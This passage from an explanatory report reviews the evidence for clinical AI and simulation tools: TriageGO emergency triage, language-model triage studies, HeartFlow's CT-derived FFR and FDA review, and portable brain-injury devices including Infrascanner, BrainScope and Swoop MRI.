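- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge the patient
- admission to hospital

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears in the patient's record within seconds, with a short explanation of which details raised or lowered the risk. The nurse can accept the suggestion or choose another level, and can record a reason for disagreeing. The maker uses these reasons to improve the model.

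These outcomes are easy to find in hospital records, but they do not quite match urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes but may go home the same day without surgery or admission. A patient with pneumonia may need admission but be able to wait an hour for it. A nurse who overrules a suggestion of low urgency for the allergic patient is using the software properly.

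### Before and after at Yale

The main study of TriageGO in use is by Andrew Taylor and colleagues, who published it in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. They compared the 180 days before and after the software went live at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. Levin and colleagues report how nurses' decisions changed:

| Level assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (high urgency) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
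| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 (low urgency) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Hospitals can often treat level 4 and 5 patients in a fast-track area without using a bed. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software.

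Moving patients out of level 3 improves triage only if they move in the right direction. The number at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed while total visits rose by 9%, which could mean that nurses stopped overrating the urgency of some patients or started underrating that of others. Comparing the two periods by the share of patients who were first assigned level 1 or 2, among those who later died or went to intensive care, would help show which happened. Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025) reports that the study showed better accuracy but gives no figures.

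The maker reports a larger effect on waiting times at Johns Hopkins, where high-risk patients received emergency care 61 to 82 minutes sooner on average. This is also a before-and-after result, and it comes from a sales white paper.

A before-and-after comparison can show that something changed when the software arrived but can't rule out other causes, such as new staff, a newly opened ward or a milder flu season. The three Yale sites started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, so a single local event is unlikely to explain a change at all of them. But if those were the first and last starting dates, the sites that started then both compared a winter with the following summer, and the first of those winters was at the height of the pandemic. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the periods may also have contributed. A comparison with similar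 hospitals without the software would have been more convincing. So would switching it on at the sites in random order, as the Houston stroke trial did.

Shorter stays can explain only part of the growth in visits, so it is easy to give the tool too much credit. Levin and colleagues say that shorter stays created room for the extra patients, but with the same beds, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients. The share of patients who gave up and left before staff had decided whether to admit them also barely changed, from about 2.3% in the first period to 2.2% in the second.

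This matters for the paper's two financial estimates, because both depend on the extra visits. The paper estimates that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs were fixed, or by $0.9 million if costs grew with each visit. Levin, the paper's lead author, now works for Danaher, the group that sells the product.

### Regulatory status

TriageGO appears to be on sale without FDA clearance. In *Clinical intelligence to support Acute and Critical Care Clinicians*, Radiometer describes the intensive care software it distributes as FDA-cleared but does not say this about TriageGO, and companies normally advertise a clearance. Yang and colleagues' statement that no AI triage tool has been cleared as a standalone device is also consistent with this, although the Army's bleeding app makes it questionable as a general claim.

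The maker could argue that TriageGO is exempt from device law because it uses a single set of vital signs, advises a health professional and displays its reasons. Alexander Friedman of Beckman Coulter, which owned TriageGO at the time, explained the legal background in a white paper posted by the health technology association HIMSS (2024). Friedman recounts the industry's argument that urgency matters only insofar as it affects whether a clinician can review the advice independently, and adds that a highly transparent product can pass that test. The white paper doesn't discuss TriageGO, but the reasons TriageGO displays are the kind of feature this argument relies on.

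The FDA largely adopted that reading in January 2026. But under its current guidance, software for decisions as urgent as triage still fails the test, so TriageGO appears to be a device. Yale began using TriageGO in 2021, before the FDA had finalized the 2022 version of the guidance.

### What the pooled studies add

Ashour (2026) systematically reviewed 27 studies on AI triage and remote triage. Only four, all in adults, were similar enough to pool for the prediction of critical illness or deterioration. Their pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a similar study elsewhere would fall, was 0.803 to 0.922 and is more useful to a hospital. In the four studies that compared AI directly with conventional triage, the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

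An AUC doesn't measure how many patients would receive a different triage level, so the review also modelled this. Per 10,000 visits, AI could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations, a form of overtriage. These figures are projections from assumed thresholds and an assumed rate of critical illness, and they have not been observed in a hospital.

A department with 200 visits a day would reach 10,000 visits in 50 days. On these projections, it would miss one fewer critically ill patient every one to four days but make one or two extra false escalations a day. Most departments would probably accept that trade-off. But the review found that many of the prediction studies were weak on calibration and external validation, and the real gain would also depend on what nurses did with the advice.

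### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias at triage means accepting the software's level when it is wrong. A nurse can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the software when it is right. A study can measure both by comparing the nurse alone, the model alone and the nurse with the model. Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive and a panel of doctors, who see neither the nurse's level nor the model's, later decides which level was correct. The results might look like this:

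| Nurse alone | Model alone | Patients | Correct when the nurse sees the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | 600 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 730 |

In this invented example, the nurses alone assign the correct triage level to 700 patients, the model alone to 750, and the nurses with the model's advice to 730. The advice helps overall, but in 30 of the 100 cases in the second row, nurses abandon a correct level for a wrong one, which is automation bias. In 90 of the 150 cases in the third row, they keep a wrong level despite correct advice. Telling the nurses to trust the model more would fix some of the 90 errors but add to the 30.

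Researchers could ask nurses to enter a triage level before seeing the one the software suggests. This would show when nurses change their minds, but the suggestion may influence them less than if they had seen it before choosing a level. Researchers could instead show the advice on randomly selected shifts and hide it on the others, while the software records its suggestions on all of them. They could then compare nurses' error rates with and without the advice, separately for patients the model rated correctly and incorrectly.

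A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York compared nurses' predictions of whether patients would need admission with a model's. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, more than 500 nurses made predictions at triage, and the comparison covered 46,912 visits. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and the model 70.8%, according to epocrates. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. This result comes from combining two predictions, not from giving nurses the model's advice, so it can't show how often nurses would have followed the model when it was wrong.

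*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* also lacks the third comparison. With physicians' decisions as the standard, nurses chose the correct level for 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Nurses would have had no easy way of knowing that ChatGPT 4o's advice would be good and Grok 3's poor.

Agreement between nurses is not a substitute for these measurements, because nurses who see the same suggestion will tend to agree even when it is wrong. The white paper on TriageGO reports that the reliability of nurses' ratings at Johns Hopkins was 70% to 85% with the software, while an international study had found less than 60% with the ESI.

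### Language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from a written description of the patient without being trained on a hospital's records. Among the 2026 evaluations, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful undertriage figures. The paper reports tests of two programs designed to communicate with patients directly. One was a language model with written instructions, and the other added triage rules. Both were tested on 10,030 records of real emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, but no patient used either program.

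| | Instructions only | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Undertriage, all patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Undertriage, trauma complaints | 14.2% | 48.6% |
| Undertriage, acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Undertriage, level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |

The better program had an undertriage rate of 13.1%, but it underrated two-thirds of the patients who needed immediate lifesaving treatment (last row). This is less alarming than it sounds because it nearly always underrated them by only one level, and level 2 patients are also a priority. A nurse who can see that someone is barely breathing would also ignore the suggestion, but a patient using the program alone at home has no nurse to catch the error.

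The added rules made the output more consistent but less accurate, so testing only for consistency would have favoured the worse program. When the researchers ran 40 written cases 20 times each, the program with the rules gave each case the same triage level every time, while the program without them gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average.

Results were also better on the written cases than on the records. Two critical care doctors gave the better program's triage recommendations an average score of 5.35 out of 6. But only five of the 40 cases were level 1, and the patient histories had a median length of 332 words. Triage nurses rarely have that much information, so the cases were probably easier than real triage.

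In a larger study (*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, 2026), Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues gave seven language models the information recorded at triage for 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared the models' answers with the levels physicians had assigned. The best agreement was 0.467, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the models overrated urgency. The researchers excluded between 2.1% and 9.6% of cases, depending on the model, because the output was unusable (for example, it named a clinic that didn't exist), but a live system would have to handle those patients.

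The models in the Greek study date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on only 50 written urology cases. Studies of real patients take longer to run, so they tend to cover models that hospitals would no longer choose.

A bedside test would first have to fix the model version and its instructions, since an update could change the results partway through. The model would then run on what nurses type at triage, including abbreviations and missing vital signs, without showing its advice to staff. For the reference standard in *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a consultant who saw neither decision reviewed the cases where ChatGPT and the triage physician disagreed. This settles disagreements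 fairly but misses patients whose urgency both underestimated. A better study would also review a random sample of cases where they agreed and check what happened to the patients afterwards.

If the AI's advice proved good enough in a silent trial, where nurses don't see it, researchers could show it to nurses on randomly chosen shifts and measure undertriage, time to treatment, and whether nurses used the advice. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a live pilot of SHAKED, an emergency department system built on several language models. The system caused no apparent safety problems, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. They may have been ignoring good advice or have learned that it told them little they didn't already know.

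Such a trial would have to be large because the most urgent patients are rare. If the true undertriage rate at level 1 is 5%, researchers would need about 460 level 1 patients to estimate it to within two percentage points. At one level 1 patient per 100 arrivals, that means 46,000 visits, and comparing shifts with and without the advice would require considerably more.

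## HeartFlow: a physics-based prediction from a scan that reached patients

HeartFlow, a California company, sells software that predicts how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. Most of the tools described so far learned from past patients' data how measurements relate to outcomes. HeartFlow's software instead builds a three-dimensional model of one patient's arteries from a CT scan and calculates the pressure inside them from the physics of fluids. Doctors use it for people with stable chest pain, not for trauma. It is still the closest precedent for software that would calculate an injury from a scan, because the FDA has authorized it and researchers have tested it in randomized trials.

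### From a CT scan to a pressure ratio

A CT angiogram shows where an artery is narrowed, but not whether the narrowing deprives the heart muscle of blood. Cardiologists can find out by measuring the fractional flow reserve (FFR). They thread a wire with a pressure sensor through the narrowing and give a drug that maximizes blood flow. The FFR is the average pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the average pressure in the aorta, the large artery that supplies the coronary arteries. If the two pressures are 75 and 100 mmHg, the FFR is 0.75.

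Doctors treat a value of 0.80 or lower as significant. According to the review *Noninvasive Physiologic Assessment of Coronary Stenoses Using Cardiac CT*, patients have fewer major cardiac events when doctors use FFR to decide which narrowings to open than when they rely on the angiogram alone. But the measurement requires a catheter in the heart's arteries. HeartFlow estimates the same ratio without one:

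1. **Artery shape.** The hospital sends the CT scan to HeartFlow, where software and human analysts trace the inside of the coronary arteries.
2. **Assumed blood flow.** The scan is a still image, so it doesn't show how fast the blood is moving. The software estimates the flow from the size of the heart muscle and the arteries, then simulates the effect of the drug.
3. **Simulation.** A computer solves the equations of fluid motion to find the pressure and speed of the blood throughout the model.
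4. **Result.** The doctor receives a picture of the arteries, coloured by FFR.

Small errors in tracing the artery can change the calculated FFR. In smooth, steady flow through a tube, the pressure drop is proportional to 1/d⁴, where d is the diameter. Suppose the aortic pressure is 100 mmHg and a narrowing lowers it by 20 mmHg, so the FFR is 0.80. If the tracing makes the narrowing 5% too thin and the flow stays the same, the calculated drop is 20 ÷ 0.95⁴, or about 24.6 mmHg, and the FFR falls to 0.75. For a 2 mm opening, 5% is a tenth of a millimetre. Real narrowings are short and irregular, so this is only a rough guide.

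The second step can also go wrong, because two people with the same heart size and the same visible arteries would get the same result even if one had disease in vessels too small for the scan to show.

### Comparison with the pressure wire

The first study, DISCOVER-FLOW, tested the software on 159 arteries in 103 patients. *Fractional Flow Reserve from Coronary CT* reports that the software classified 84% of the arteries correctly, compared with 59% for the CT scan alone. A larger study, DeFACTO, then missed its target. The researchers wanted the lower confidence limit for accuracy to exceed 70%, but *"Virtual" (Computed) Fractional Flow Reserve* reports an accuracy of 73% with a confidence interval of 67% to 78%.

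HeartFlow revised its software and tried again in the NXT study, which Norgaard, Leipsic and colleagues (2014) describe in *Diagnostic performance of noninvasive fractional flow reserve derived from coronary computed tomography*. All 254 patients were already due for a catheter angiogram. Each had a CT scan first, and an independent laboratory calculated the FFR without knowing the wire measurement. The published percentages imply these numbers of patients:

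| | Flagged, of 80 with a measured FFR of 0.80 or lower | Flagged, of 174 with a higher FFR | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan alone | 75 | 115 | 94% | 34% |
| HeartFlow | 69 | 37 | 86% | 79% |

Compared with the scan alone, HeartFlow removed two-thirds of the false alarms but missed 11 patients instead of 5. Its likelihood ratio for a positive result was about 4, against 1.4 for the scan. *Current State of Computed Tomography Derived Fractional Flow Reserve (FFR-CT)* cites a later meta-analysis that found a similar balance between sensitivity (80.9%) and specificity (83.1%) for this type of software.

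The software is better at sorting patients than at measuring pressure. Its values were 0.03 too low on average, and for results between 0.76 and 0.80 the standard deviation of the error was 0.08. Patients with a calculated FFR of 0.78 would therefore have a measured value of about 0.81 on average, and about half of them would be above the cutoff.

These figures also leave out scans that the software could not use. The team's conference slides show that 44 patients (13%) were excluded because of image artefacts. They also show that HeartFlow paid for the study but had no part in analysing the data. In a later registry of 2,778 patients, HeartFlow rejected 2.9% of scans for poor quality. It could not analyse 8.4% of 10,621 consecutive scans from ordinary practice, so about one patient in twelve needed another scan or a different test.

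### The FDA's decision in 2014

HeartFlow had no predicate device, so it submitted a De Novo request in November 2013, which the FDA granted a year later. The main evidence in the decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, is the NXT study. HeartFlow had set modest goals for the study's per-artery results: a lower confidence limit above 65% for sensitivity and above 55% for specificity. The lower limits were 75.3% and 81.5%. The FDA had not agreed to those goals in advance, because the study took place outside the United States, but it accepted the results.

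The FDA also looked at evidence about the simulation itself. Researchers had compared the calculated flow speeds with laser and MRI measurements in a laboratory model of an artery. HeartFlow had also tested whether its analysts got consistent results, including when images were poor and when analysts had minimal training. The FDA gave little weight to animal studies because healthy animals' arteries are a poor substitute for diseased human ones.

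When the scan is unclear, an analyst has to decide where the artery wall is. The FDA warns in its summary that such assumptions can affect the result.

NXT had other limits. It included no Black patients, and 1.2% of participants were Hispanic. Every participant was already going to have a catheter angiogram, whereas the software is most useful for deciding who needs one. The FDA acknowledged that the results might not apply to a broader group.

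The decision created a new device type, and eCFR's *Coronary vascular physiologic simulation software device* sets out its special controls. Makers must use non-clinical tests to show that the flow calculation is valid, then compare its output with a clinically accepted measurement in representative patients. They must report how many scans they reject, how consistent the results are and how large the errors are across the range of values. The label must state the model's key assumptions. As with the sepsis and bleeding software, the controls set no minimum accuracy and don't require a trial of patient outcomes.

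HeartFlow tested version 2.0 on scans from the same NXT patients. Innolitics lists a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 84.9%, almost unchanged from the previous version. Reusing the data allows a direct comparison between versions and spares patients more invasive pressure-wire measurements. But developers who know how the old version performed on these scans can tune the new one to them, even unintentionally, so each reuse makes the test less independent.

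### What happened when doctors used it

In NXT the doctors never saw the calculated values. PLATFORM, the first large study of their effect on care, compared a CT scan and selective use of HeartFlow with going straight to a catheter angiogram. *Non-invasive physiological assessment of coronary artery obstruction on coronary computed tomography angiography* reports that the rate of angiograms that found no obstructive disease was 12% with the CT strategy and 73% without it. Costs over a year were lower with the CT strategy, and clinical outcomes were equivalent. The study compared successive groups of patients and did not randomize them. The 73% rate also suggests that many patients in the comparison group had little need of an angiogram, which would make almost any sensible test look effective.

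Two randomized trials followed. FORECAST assigned 1,400 people with stable chest pain to usual testing or to a CT scan, with HeartFlow used if the scan showed a narrowing above 40%. *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology* reports that 19% of the HeartFlow group had a catheter angiogram, compared with 25% of the usual-testing group, but costs did not differ significantly. PRECISE, with 2,103 patients, reduced the number of angiograms that found no obstructive disease but had no statistically significant effect on deaths and heart attacks at one year. Its strategy also included postponing tests for people at minimal risk and giving the rest a CT scan, so the trial can't show how much of the reduction came from HeartFlow.

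FUSION, published in August 2026, isolates that contribution better because everyone had already had the CT scan. Researchers at 12 Dutch hospitals enrolled 528 patients with narrowings of 50% to 90% and randomly assigned half of them to have a HeartFlow analysis. AJMC's *FFRCT Helps Cut Unnecessary Heart Angiograms by 44%* (2026) gives these results:

| | HeartFlow | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Angiogram without obstructive disease, 90 days | 18% | 33% |
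| Angiogram without obstructive disease, 1 year | 22% | 39% |
| Any catheter angiogram, 1 year | 43% | 61% |
| Treatment to reopen or bypass an artery, 1 year | 20% | 20% |
| Average heart disease costs, 1 year | €3,842 | €3,415 |

About one patient in six avoided an angiogram that would have found nothing to treat. The equal treatment rates suggest that doctors missed few people who needed a procedure, although the trial was too small to compare deaths or heart attacks. The cost figures assume €1,000 per analysis. If every patient in the HeartFlow group had an analysis, the price would have to fall to about €570 for the two groups to cost the same. *Trial Shows FFRCT Analysis Reduces Unnecessary Invasive Heart Procedures* (Hodson, 2026) reports that a Dutch government programme paid for the trial, which makes it more independent than NXT.

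A trial has now directly compared calculated and measured FFR as guides to treatment, using a different product, FFRangio. FFRangio calculates FFR from the X-ray images taken during a catheter angiogram, so it replaces the wire but not the catheter. The American College of Cardiology's *ALL-RISE* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to the wire in a randomized trial of 1,930 patients.

### Sudden chest pain

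None of this evidence supports using HeartFlow for an emergency patient. NXT excluded people with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina, as did FUSION, according to its design paper, *Addition of FFRct in the diagnostic pathway of patients*. The 2014 label warns that results may be delayed and that doctors should not use the software where "urgent and timely workup and evaluation is critical". *Evolving Diagnostic and Management Advances in Coronary Heart Disease* reports that each analysis in DeFACTO took about six hours. HeartFlow has since automated more of the work.

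The official indication has widened. In 2019 it covered only "clinically stable symptomatic patients", according to Innolitics. The version the FDA cleared in July 2025 is for adults with suspected coronary artery disease, without the word "stable". A hospital might read that as including people who arrive with sudden chest pain, but the validation in the 2025 summary concerns a retrained algorithm for measuring plaque, the fatty deposits in the artery wall. It doesn't show that the calculated FFR is accurate, or arrives soon enough, in an emergency.

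### How the FDA judges a simulation

In November 2023 the agency published FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). This guidance builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Both appeared after HeartFlow's De Novo decision, but their terms fit the product well:

| Term | Meaning | For HeartFlow |
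|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The model's role in answering a specific question | Helping a doctor decide whether a narrowing needs a catheter test, alongside symptoms and other results |
| Model risk | The possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone | A missed narrowing that causes a heart attack, or an unnecessary procedure that causes a stroke |
| Verification | Checking that the software solves its equations correctly | Dividing the artery into smaller pieces and confirming that the FFR hardly changes |
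| Validation | Comparing the model with the real world | The laboratory flow tests and the pressure wire in NXT |
| Uncertainty analysis | Finding out how far doubtful inputs could change the result | Moving the artery wall within the blur of the scan, varying the assumed flow, and recording the range of FFRs |

If HeartFlow assumed too much blood flow, its software could pass verification by solving the equations correctly but fail validation because the resulting pressure was wrong.

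The guidance has nine steps. The maker states the question, the context of use and the model risk, then plans its evidence and explains why that evidence should be enough. The FDA recommends discussing the plan in a pre-submission before testing. The maker then runs the tests, judges whether the results support the intended use, and writes a report. Higher risk calls for more rigorous tests, but the guidance sets no pass mark. V&V 40 largely assumes that engineers will validate a model on a laboratory bench. The FDA added other kinds of evidence, including comparisons with patients.

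Model risk depends partly on how much the decision relies on the model. In the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, the presenter said the model's influence may be fairly low if clinicians are meant to use other information as well, as HeartFlow's label specifies. Another FDA speaker said influence is generally higher when the model is itself the device. FUSION supports the second view. Adding the calculation clearly changed decisions, cutting the share of patients who had a catheter angiogram from 61% to 43%. A maker who rated the influence as low because of the label would be underestimating the risk.

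### Neural networks that imitate a simulation

The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, and excludes standalone machine learning. HeartFlow is now a hybrid, because it simulates blood flow and has also used deep learning since 2015. For hybrids, the webinar's speakers recommended that the maker separate the two parts as far as possible, then assess the simulation under this guidance and the machine learning under the FDA's other advice. They also recommended asking the agency early about anything unclear. The FDA's draft credibility framework for AI models covers drugs, not devices.

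The parts are much harder to separate when a neural network replaces the simulation. A developer might do this for speed, by running a slow simulation on thousands of artery shapes and training a network to reproduce the results in seconds. The webinar mentions this design as one kind of hybrid. The finished product no longer solves the equations of fluid motion, so verifying the original simulation shows that the training examples were calculated correctly but doesn't show that the network learned to reproduce them. An ordinary network can also give a physically impossible answer for an unusual artery, such as more blood leaving a branching point than entering it.

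The developer has to test the network directly against pressure-wire measurements as well as against the simulation, because the network can share the simulation's errors. Suppose the simulation reads FFR 0.04 too high in patients with a certain heart condition, and the network reproduces its results exactly. Comparing the two would show no error, but a patient with a measured FFR of 0.78 would get a result of 0.82 and might not be treated.

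If the network matches the wire in enough patients, it is reasonable to trust the network for patients like those in the study, whether or not the physics is right. A verified simulation also gives some reason to trust the result for an artery unlike any that the researchers tested. A network without that support needs clinical data from a wider range of patients.

### A direct measurement and enough time

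Researchers could make that comparison for HeartFlow because doctors already had a way to measure the predicted quantity in the same patient. The people in NXT were going to have a catheter angiogram anyway, so it was acceptable to take a wire measurement in all of them. Nearly a third had a low FFR, which was enough for a study of 254 people to estimate sensitivity. Earlier trials had shown that treatment guided by the wire measurement helps patients, so agreement with it was clinically meaningful. Brain simulations can't be checked this way because nobody can put a gauge into a living person's brain to record its strain during an accident.

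HeartFlow also had time to run its calculation, because a coronary narrowing usually changes slowly in a stable patient. The NXT researchers could take the wire measurement an average of 18 days after the scan and still treat the two as describing the artery in the same condition. A six-hour calculation made little difference to a patient whose angiogram was two weeks away.

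## Portable devices for finding brain injury

HeartFlow's patients can usually wait for their results, but someone bleeding inside the skull may not be able to, because the blood collects in a closed space and presses on the brain. CT is the standard test, but the patient has to get to a scanner. Fewer than 10% of adults' CT scans after a head injury show a clinically significant finding, according to ADLM's *Can a Blood Test Safely Reduce Unnecessary CT Imaging* (2026). A portable device could find those few patients sooner or spare some of the others the trip to a scanner. Unlike the software that flags urgent CT scans, it can examine people who haven't been scanned yet.

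| Device | What it measures | What the user sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrascanner | Near-infrared light absorbed by blood | A sign of bleeding under one part of the skull | FDA-cleared |
| BrainScope | Electrical activity at the forehead | Negative, equivocal or positive | FDA-cleared |
| Swoop | MRI signal in a weak magnetic field | Pictures of the brain | FDA-cleared |
| First Responder | Radio signals altered by tissue | Whether there is bleeding, and where | Prototype |

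### Infrascanner

Infrascanner shines a laser through the scalp and skull and measures how much light reaches a detector 4 cm away. Haemoglobin absorbs this light, so less of it returns from a pool of blood than from normal tissue. The user scans the places where injuries most often bleed, which takes about two minutes. The device reports bleeding if two areas differ by 0.2 in optical density, which means one returns about 37% less light than the other.

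The FDA's December 2024 clearance of Infrascanner covers patients aged two and over, in hospital, under a physician's direction. The device can detect a bleed as small as 3.5 mL (less than a teaspoon) or as deep as 2.5 cm below the brain's surface, but not one that is both that small and that deep. The clearance excludes the cerebellum and brainstem. Doctors may use a positive result as evidence of bleeding, but they must never use the device "to rule out" a bleed.

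The main accuracy study in that clearance took place at Mbarara hospital in Uganda, where Duke University researchers enrolled 672 consecutive patients who had a head CT for a known or suspected injury. Only 387 had both CT and Infrascanner results. The analysis excluded patients with small brain bruises outside the device's range, which left 345. Infrascanner flagged 126 of the 138 patients with a bleed it was designed to detect, a sensitivity of 91.3%. It also flagged 126 of the 207 others, so its specificity was only 39.1%. Nearly three-quarters of the patients had bleeding under the skin of the face or scalp, which also absorbs light and may explain many of the false alarms.

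The exclusions matter because a doctor can't know in advance whether a bruise is out of the device's range. With the 42 excluded patients counted, the device's sensitivity would have been 70% if it had missed them all, and about 84% if it had flagged them as often as it flagged uninjured people.

These results show that the device is better at lowering suspicion of a bleed than at confirming it, yet the label allows its use only for confirmation. A positive result was only 1.5 times as common in patients with a bleed as in those without one. If 10% of patients have a bleed, a positive result raises the risk to about 14%, while a negative one lowers it to 2.4%. The FDA still had good reason for the restriction, because the device missed one in twelve of the bleeds within its detection range.

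NEJM Clinician reported that an earlier model, by contrast, had lower sensitivity (75%) than specificity (82%), and advised waiting for more data before widespread use. The FDA based its authorization of that model on a comparison with 383 CT scans, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA OKs handheld skull scanning device*.

The 2024 version has a laser twice as powerful as the previous version's, because the weaker one could not get readings from some people with very dark skin. The Ugandan study included three such patients, and the new laser got readings from all of them. This shows the change was worthwhile, but three patients are too few to measure accuracy. The company also tested the laser on a model head with filters that imitated different skin colours.

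### BrainScope

BrainScope uses a disposable headset to record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), mainly from the forehead. A machine-learning model analyzes the recording for patterns associated with injuries that a CT scan would show. The result is negative, equivocal or positive, with no image or indication of where an injury might be.

The FDA's 2018 clearance limits this test to patients aged 18 to 85 who hit their head in the past 72 hours and whom a doctor is considering for a CT scan. Patients must also score at least 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening, speech and movement from 3 to 15. A negative result "likely corresponds" to a clear CT scan, but the device must not replace the scan. This restriction is hard to apply in practice because a doctor gains little from a negative result unless it leads them to cancel the scan, which would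 be using the device as a substitute. The wording makes most sense for a doctor who was already leaning against a scan.

Innolitics' *BrainScope TBI* describes a 2019 version that added a separate concussion score for people aged 13 to 25. In a study of 580 people, including healthy volunteers, the score had 86% sensitivity and 71% specificity.

Innolitics' *Ahead 300*, which covers an earlier model, reports that the validation trial for detecting CT-visible injuries included 720 adults. Their average coma score was 14.97, so at least 96% must have scored the maximum of 15. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about patients who score 13 or 14, although the clearance includes them. BrainScope advertises 99% sensitivity for bleeding in its FDA validation study.

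A separate study enrolled 1,470 people at 16 US emergency departments. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* reports a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of about 59.5% against CT. Two of the three versions of the model flagged every clinically significant injury, such as a large pool of blood. The participants included healthy controls, who may be easier to distinguish from injured patients than people with a headache and a normal scan are. In a smaller study described in the same review, the device's score rose with the volume of blood, so small bleeds are probably the easiest to miss.

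CT is also an imperfect reference for a device that measures function. *The power of public–private partnership in medical technology innovation* points out that a concussion can disturb the brain's electrical activity without showing on CT. If the device flagged such a patient, the study would count a false positive. This probably accounts for some of BrainScope's false positives, but nobody can say how many without another test for those patients.

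Field experience with the device is still limited. BrainScope posted a report on one nine-month military deployment in which staff used the device 13 times and got 11 negative results. Only two of those 11 patients had a CT scan. Both scans were clear, but the report can't show whether the device missed an injury in the other nine.

### Swoop and low-field MRI

Hyperfine's Swoop is an MRI scanner for the head that staff can bring to a patient's bed. It weighs about 320 kg, which is too heavy for a medic to carry. The FDA cleared the latest version on August 19, 2026, for patients of any age "where full diagnostic examination is not clinically practical". A trained physician has to interpret the images. The specified settings are healthcare facilities such as emergency rooms and intensive care units, not ambulances.

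The portable MRI scanner's magnet has a strength of about 64 millitesla, compared with 3 tesla for a typical high-end hospital scanner. MRI works because hydrogen nuclei in the body behave like tiny magnets. The scanner's field makes slightly more of them point one way than the other, and only this surplus produces a signal. The surplus shrinks in proportion to the field, so the portable scanner's signal is at least 47 times weaker.

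The scanner can compensate for its weak signal in two simple ways. It can repeat the measurement and average the results, but quadrupling the number of repeats only doubles the signal relative to the noise, so making up a factor of 47 would take about 2,200 repeats. It can also divide the brain into larger pieces. Pieces 3.6 times as wide in every direction contain 47 times as much tissue, but a thin layer of blood may then share a piece with healthy brain and become hard to distinguish from it.

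Longer scans also give the patient more time to move. An MRI scanner collects data for the whole image throughout the scan, so a brief movement can blur the entire image or create ghost copies of the skull. The review *Portable Medical Imaging in Modern Healthcare* (Habchi, Kheddar and colleagues, 2026) lists movement, vibration, electromagnetic interference and poor operator training among the main threats to portable images.

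Swoop is good at showing large changes. Bleeding or swelling on one side can push the brain across the middle of the skull. Doctors call this midline shift and treat it as a sign of dangerous pressure. *Bedside detection of intracranial midline shift using portable magnetic resonance imaging* (Sheth, Yuen and colleagues, 2022) compared Swoop-type scans with ordinary MRI or CT in brain-injured patients. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 96%, according to *Current role of portable MRI in diagnosis of acute neurological conditions*. Several of the researchers worked for Hyperfine. A blurry image can still show midline shift because it depends on the position of large structures, and a program could measure it for the same reason.

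The same review gives a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 96.6% for bleeding within the brain, so the scans missed about one bleed in five. An earlier study found a lesion on every scan. These results may not apply to trauma, because bleeding within brain tissue is typical of strokes, whereas injuries often cause thin layers of blood around the brain. In a study of mild head injury described below, 77% of patients with a positive CT had blood in the fluid-filled space around the brain.

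### Detail that AI reconstruction can remove or invent

Swoop uses a neural network, trained on examples of what images look like without noise, to turn its noisy signal into a clearer picture. The network may smooth away a faint bleed that resembles noise, or sharpen noise that resembles an edge into a structure that isn't there.

Hyperfine told the FDA that its models learn only to remove noise and artefacts, and that the design prevents them from changing features such as injuries. It trained them on small patches of MRI scans and of ordinary pictures. Training on patches probably makes the models less likely to fill in a whole structure that brains usually have, but it offers less protection for a bleed a few millimetres wide, which can fit inside one patch.

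For the 2026 clearance, the company tested the network in three ways:

- **Known originals.** It turned finished images into artificial scanner data and reconstructed them. The network's pictures were closer to the originals than those from a conventional method.
- **Contrast.** In 51 images from 13 patients, it measured how clearly 162 marked areas of disease stood out from healthy tissue. They stood out at least as well with the network.
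- **Radiologists' ratings.** Five radiologists compared 152 images side by side with conventional versions. On average they gave the network's images the highest score for quality and found the diagnosis consistent.

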